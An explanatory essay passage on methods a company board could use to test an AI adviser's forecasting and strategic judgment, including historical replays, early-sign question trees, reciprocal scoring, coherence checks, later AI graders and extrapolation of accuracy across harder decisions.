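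Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, let eight newer models read much more widely. The models could search 20 million archived news pages and the live web, where a separate AI reviewer withheld any page containing information from after July 1, 2026. They answered all 287 questions as of that date, including whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter would exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter.

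The reviewer saw neither the question nor its answer. A reviewer that knows the answer may remove a genuine old forecast because it came true, as one did with a prediction of award nominations in an earlier benchmark, and the remaining pages will then favor the wrong answer. The reviewer withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. When it rechecked 3,087 pages with more effort, it judged that 14 it had previously passed disclosed later information.

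On the 54 questions that also had a Polymarket price, the leading systems did about as well as the price, but on about a quarter of all the questions, the systems did worse on average than a forecaster who always answers 50%. Wang and colleagues had recorded what each system read, so they could trace some of the errors. Systems had given unofficial reports more weight than newer official statements, followed a popular consensus that proved wrong, or applied sound evidence to the wrong case. Such detail would help a board see how an adviser goes wrong as well as how often.

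These questions resolved within weeks or months, and it is hard to test current AI systems over longer periods. Screening the material can't remove what a model learned in training, so a replay is a fair test only for events after the training data ends. In December 2026, a replay for an adviser whose training data ends in June can cover six months at most. A replay is faster than a live record started in June, since the company can ask hundreds of questions in a day, but it can't cover a longer period.

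To replay a decision from 2006, the company would need a model trained only on text written before the decision. Some researchers train models on text from restricted periods, but such a model would differ from the one the board wants to consult and would probably be a weaker adviser. Testers could instead disguise an old case by changing the names, though a model trained on accounts of a famous case may still recognize it.

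Even a replay with no leaks can only be checked against what actually happened. Suppose the adviser sees what Shell's managers knew before the oil crises of the 1970s and recommends keeping all the refining capacity. Nobody can look up how that would have turned out for Shell. A replay can therefore test forecasts of what followed the actual choice, but not the comparison of options behind the recommendation.

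The choice of cases can also make history look more predictable than it was. Ye and colleagues kept only questions that an automated check rated as strongly covered in the archive, and the check looked for posts supporting the outcome that occurred. This makes sense for testing whether a model can use good evidence, but it tends to leave out events that surprised everybody, which a board fears most when it releases a new kind of model.

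### Early signs of a distant outcome

The board can instead look for events in the next year or two that would help it forecast the next ten. The 2022 report by Karger and colleagues on the trade-off between rigor and relevance describes two ways to organize such questions. One is a question cluster, a set of early signs that each have their own link to the outcome. For a scenario in which AI causes major disruption to white-collar work by 2040, experts nominated three signs in 2015. They looked for signs closely correlated with the outcome but not with one another, so that each would add information.

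A conditional tree, the method behind the interviews with AI experts that produced 75 new questions, puts the events in order. Forecasters estimate the chance of each event given the ones before it. To rate a branching event, Karger and colleagues propose an "evidence ratio". It is the gap between the average forecast of the distant outcome if the event happens and the average if it does not, divided by how much forecasters disagree within each case. (The divisor is the mean of the two standard deviations, plus a small constant.)

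Suppose three forecasters consider whether criminals will use an older published model in a fraud of over $10 million by the end of next year. If that happens, they put the chance of serious misuse of the new model at 16%, 18% and 20%. If it does not, they say 5%, 6% and 7%. Leaving out the constant:

Evidence ratio: (18 − 6) ÷ ((2 + 1) ÷ 2) = 8

With the same averages but wider disagreement (6%, 18% and 30% in one case, 1%, 6% and 11% in the other), the ratio would be only 1.4. A question about who will win the World Series would have a ratio close to zero.

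A useful sign must also have a fair chance of appearing. Karger and colleagues point out that a Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise the risk of nuclear extinction but is extremely unlikely. A small naval clash in the South China Sea is far more likely, they note, but would barely change anyone's estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute compared some of its 75 questions with popular ones using a measure that accounts for both how much an event would change the estimate and how likely the event is.

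The board can use a tree to test its adviser by scoring the adviser's forecasts of the early events and checking whether the adviser then changes its long-run forecast as it said it would. Suppose the adviser gives the fraud a 25% chance, and puts the risk of serious misuse at 22% if the fraud happens and 6% if it does not. Its overall forecast should be 0.25 × 22% + 0.75 × 6% = 10%. If the fraud happens and the adviser still forecasts 10% instead of 22%, with no other news to explain it, the board has found a fault in the adviser's reasoning. The institute suggests checking its human forecasters the same way when their questions begin to resolve in 2030.

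Neither check shows that the link between the early sign and the distant outcome is real. Even the direction of a link can be uncertain. In the institute's study, experts thought human extinction would be more than twice as likely if, by 2030, AI systems had restricted people's rights or assets in some country beyond a set threshold. Freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year would count. Yet in the institute's later project with sceptics, which included many of the same experts, the worried participants said they would become less worried about extinction after a series of AI disasters that killed many people or did great damage, mostly because leaders and the public would take the danger more seriously.

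Both answers may be right, since the events differ. Only four to six experts answered each question in the first study. But an adviser who correctly predicted such a disaster would not have shown whether it made the later outcome more or less likely. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody yet knows how quickly the links between early signs and later outcomes weaken. Early signs provide some evidence sooner, but the most important part of the adviser's reasoning remains unscored until the distant outcome arrives.

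### Predicting what other good judges will say

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to score forecasts that will never resolve. Organizers recruit people with strong forecasting records and divide them into two teams that cannot communicate with each other. Each forecaster predicts the other team's median forecast, and closer predictions earn larger prizes. The organizers can calculate the scores as soon as everybody has answered, even if the question is about the next century or a policy that no government will adopt.

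Forecasters might try to win without doing any research. If they were asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next hundred years, they could all match by answering zero. But if each forecaster believes that somebody on the other team will research the question properly, and that careful research tends to lead to similar answers, the best way to match is to do the research too. For this reason, the organizers choose people who have reputations to protect.

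In the first of two studies, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, a little under four weeks ahead. The researchers offered one group prizes for accuracy, another group prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third group prizes drawn by lot. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate and both beat the third. On a second measure, which covered each forecaster's full range of estimates, the group rewarded for accuracy did slightly better. The study is good evidence that the prizes encourage honest effort, but all ten questions had answers within the month.

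The second study asked questions whose answers could not be checked. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under each of 13 policies and without them. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. The top policy in the pooled forecasts combined compulsory masks, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order. The forecasts implied that it would save more than 40,000 lives that year.

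The forecasts that assumed no new policy could be checked, and they were far too low. The forecasters expected 280,000 deaths in 2020, and there were about 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but roughly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Separate teams can share an error when they read the same news and the same epidemiological models. The ranking of policies could still be right, because it depends on differences between forecasts. Later research supported parts of it, such as the low rank of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. But several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had rated the best single policy, though the orders in those studies were often less strict than the one the forecasters considered.

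A board could ask its adviser to predict a panel's median forecasts of misuse with and without publication. A bad miss would show that the adviser misunderstands what informed people believe. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports this mistake among the participants most worried about AI, who overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of the danger.

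A good score is harder to interpret. Suppose the panel's median is 4%, but the adviser has noticed a danger the panel missed and puts the risk at 12%. The adviser gets a perfect score for predicting the panel's 4%, and the scoring gives it no reason to mention its own estimate. Reciprocal scoring therefore cannot identify an adviser with better judgment than the panel, which is the kind a board would most like to find.

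It also does not settle disputes. In that tournament, the specialists and the superforecasters barely converged over four months of discussion, so an adviser's score on such questions would depend on which group the organizers put on the panel.

Replacing the panel with AI systems would be cheaper, but it would increase the risk of shared error. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) reports that two AI judges gave the same verdict on 95% of possible matches. Most of these were not matches, however, and the published figures imply that the judges would have agreed about 89% of the time by chance, given how often each one found a match. The paper also warns that their agreement does not rule out a shared bias.

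### Forecasts that have to fit together

Sometimes a board can find an error without knowing any results. Suppose the adviser puts the chance of serious misuse within three years of publication at 10%. Asked separately, it puts the chance of no serious misuse over the same period at 97%. The two should add up to 100%, not 107%, so at least one is wrong by at least 3.5 points. The adviser based its recommendation on a 6-point difference between publishing and withholding, and an error of 3.5 points is more than half of that.

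Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, test AI forecasts against three rules of this kind:

- The probabilities of an event and of its opposite must add up to 1.
- If exactly one of several outcomes must happen, their probabilities must add up to 1.
- An event cannot be more likely than another event that it implies. A candidate cannot be more likely to win by at least 5% of the vote than by at least 1%.

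AI systems often break these rules because they usually answer each question separately. Yuan and colleagues started with forecasts by GPT-5.1, wrote groups of related questions around each original question, and trained a smaller model to revise the forecasts using the reasoning behind all of them. They compared this method with several others, and the table shows how each one changed the Brier score and the size of the violations of the first two rules, relative to the original forecasts.

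| Method | Brier score | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model | 9.3% better | 86% smaller |
| Average of ten separate attempts | 6.6% better | 42% smaller |
| Mathematical adjustment to consistent forecasts | 2.8% better | Eliminated |
| A language model without the special training | 4.0% worse | Eliminated |

The language model without special training made the forecasts perfectly consistent but less accurate. An adviser can easily be consistent and wrong, for example by saying that every new model has a 1% chance of causing serious harm and a 99% chance of causing none when the true risk is 10%. The trained model did better partly because it could compare the reasons for each forecast. When the researchers removed the reasons, the improvement in the Brier score fell from 9.3% to 2.7%.

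Coherence checks are valuable to a board because they work on questions over any time horizon, including questions about the option it will reject. They can show that an adviser must be wrong somewhere, but passing them shows only that the adviser has avoided one kind of error. Passing also becomes less informative once developers train systems to be consistent, as Yuan and colleagues did. The checks can't resolve a dispute about aims, since two directors who want opposite things can both be consistent.

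### Grades from a later judge

Another possibility is to have a better-informed evaluator grade the decision later. The forecasting researcher Ozzie Gooen has proposed that an adviser recommend a strategy today, and that people agree to let whichever AI evaluator is most trusted in ten years grade it on a numerical scale. They could also wait until an AI system meets a standard set in advance. Meanwhile, forecasters predict the grade, and decision-makers can use those predictions immediately.

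Forecasters might expect a grade of 70 out of 100 for withholding the weights and 45 for publishing them. The evaluator could grade just a few of the recommendations, picked at random after the forecasts were in, and forecasters would still have to take all of them seriously.

The proposal could narrow all three gaps. The board would have the forecasts within days, and an evaluator in 2036 may understand the causes much better than anyone does now. The proposal would also give people who disagree a common standard, if they accept the evaluator's values. A director who thinks hospital scans matter more than fraud losses has no reason to accept a grade based on the opposite priority. The board would also have to specify whether the evaluator should grade how things turned out or how good the advice was given what the adviser could have known in 2026.

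The evaluator will have ten more years of history, but only the history that followed the board's actual choice. To grade the other option, it will have to work out what would have happened, with no answer to check against. Some current AI judges do very badly without one. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested judges on answers to numerical questions about a type of solar cell. Without the correct answers, one small model accepted 46% of the wrong answers and another 58%. Both made the systems they were judging look more than twice as accurate as they were.

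An evaluator in 2036 should be far better than these small models. But people would still have to decide whether to trust it on counterfactuals nobody can check, as the board must with its adviser now. The evaluator could also share the adviser's mistakes if developers trained both on much of the same text. A company could try a shorter version, with an evaluator grading recommendations after one year. That would show whether forecasters can predict the grades, but not whether the grades are right.

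### Harder decisions with the answers withheld

A company can also sort decisions by difficulty, train and adjust its adviser on the easier kinds, and then test it once on a harder kind, with the answers hidden until then, to see whether its skill carries over. The test can help distinguish an adviser with generally good judgment from one that judges well only on familiar, checkable decisions, provided that the second usually fails it. The answers must stay hidden from the developers as well as the adviser. If the developers see a poor result, make changes and test again, they gradually prepare the adviser for the harder kind too.

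Ryan Greenblatt considers a much larger version of the board's problem in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (Redwood Research, February 2026). The essay is about handing AI systems nearly all the work of managing the risks of AI, including strategic decisions. Greenblatt mostly assumes, as the board does, that the systems are not deceiving their testers. Even so, people would be relying on them for work that nobody can check, so part of the testing would have to establish that good performance on checkable work generalizes to it.

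Greenblatt suggests several tests. In one, developers could take a field that people already understand well, such as string theory, train a model without the field's later work, and see whether it makes sensible progress from an early, confused stage. Another test uses conceptual research that organizations have never published. The model cannot have read this research, so testers can see whether it reaches the same findings or improves on them.

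Developers could also leave forecasting out of a system's training, then test the system by giving it large resources and asking for the best forecasts it can produce. To do well, it would have to decide which evidence to trust, how to divide its effort, and perhaps how to train a copy of itself for the job. These choices resemble strategy more than a single forecast does, and the forecasts could still be scored. The test would not work on a system already trained on forecasting questions, such as the one Yuan and colleagues trained.

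AI systems work quickly, so testing them on long projects is less difficult than it seems. Testers could run a trial one fifth as long as the period over which they plan to rely on a system, then extrapolate to the full period. Greenblatt thinks judging the result is harder. In some fields, people would need many months or even years to check several years' worth of conceptual work. In philosophy and similar subjects, extra effort may not produce a reliable verdict, and developers who adjust a system until experts approve of it may reproduce the experts' judgment, including its errors.

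To find out how much this matters, testers could make their checking worse on purpose. For example, they could train one copy of a system with feedback from experts and another with feedback from novices, then have the best experts grade both. If the second copy does almost as well, its performance depends little on how well people checked its training, which is encouraging for work that nobody can check well. If it does much worse, testers should expect trouble on such work. Ideally, they would repeat this with many levels of feedback and lengths of task and plot the results as a curve. Greenblatt expects the actual measurements to be messier, and thinks such testing will help developers improve their systems but won't provide a high level of assurance. If strategic decisions were the only thing testers could not assess, people could keep making those decisions themselves for a time.

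### Extending the curve one step further

Replaying history, using early signs and testing on held-out kinds of decision can all score judgment against known results. The decisions they test are therefore checkable, however difficult or unfamiliar, and success shows that skill carries over from some checkable decisions to others. Coherence checks and reciprocal scoring can be used on questions that have no known result, but they don't compare judgments with what happened.

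The company might still measure how accuracy declines as decisions become harder, and use the trend to estimate accuracy on the next kind. Suppose it tests its adviser on three increasingly hard kinds of decision, with 200 decisions of each kind, and the adviser is right on 90%, 80% and 70% of them. A straight line through these results gives 60% for a fourth, harder kind. The 95% margin of error from chance variation is about nine points either way for this estimate, compared with about six for the third kind, because an error in the slope has a larger effect the further the line is extended.

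This margin assumes that the decline continues at the same rate. The company can partly test that assumption by using the first two kinds to predict the third before it looks at the answers. If it predicts 70% and finds 70%, and similar predictions succeed for other advisers, it has some reason to extrapolate again. But it should not use the rate of decline from another subject, because forecasters' errors grew much faster for borders than for nuclear weapons in the study by Tetlock and colleagues.

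The company also needs to know how far away the next kind of decision is. This is simple for time horizons, since if the three kinds have results after one, two and three years, a four-year decision is one step further. But novelty has no such unit, so nobody can say whether a model with new abilities is one step beyond the last model or five. Five steps along this line would put the adviser's accuracy at 20%.

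Whether the slope can be extended to the next kind of decision also depends on why that kind has no scores. If the company never collected the results, as doctors do not collect them from patients who have no biopsy, the unscored decisions may be much like the scored ones, and a short extension is reasonable. But the weights question has no score because publication would change what rivals, criminals and regulators do, and would remove any chance of seeing the alternative. If these features also make good judgment harder, accuracy could fall sharply at the point where measurement stops, and the fall could not be detected from the slope measured on earlier kinds. Training an adviser with worse feedback can show how it copes with poor lessons, but not how it copes when other people respond to its advice.

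A measured decline in accuracy is therefore better evidence against relying on an adviser than for relying on one. If the adviser is right on only 55% of the hardest two-option decisions that the company can check, the board has little reason to expect better on the decision about the weights. If it is right on 85% of them, the board can be more confident that the adviser's judgment is generally good. But any estimate of its accuracy on the weights still depends on an assumption about how accuracy changes between those decisions and this one, which none of the company's tests has measured.
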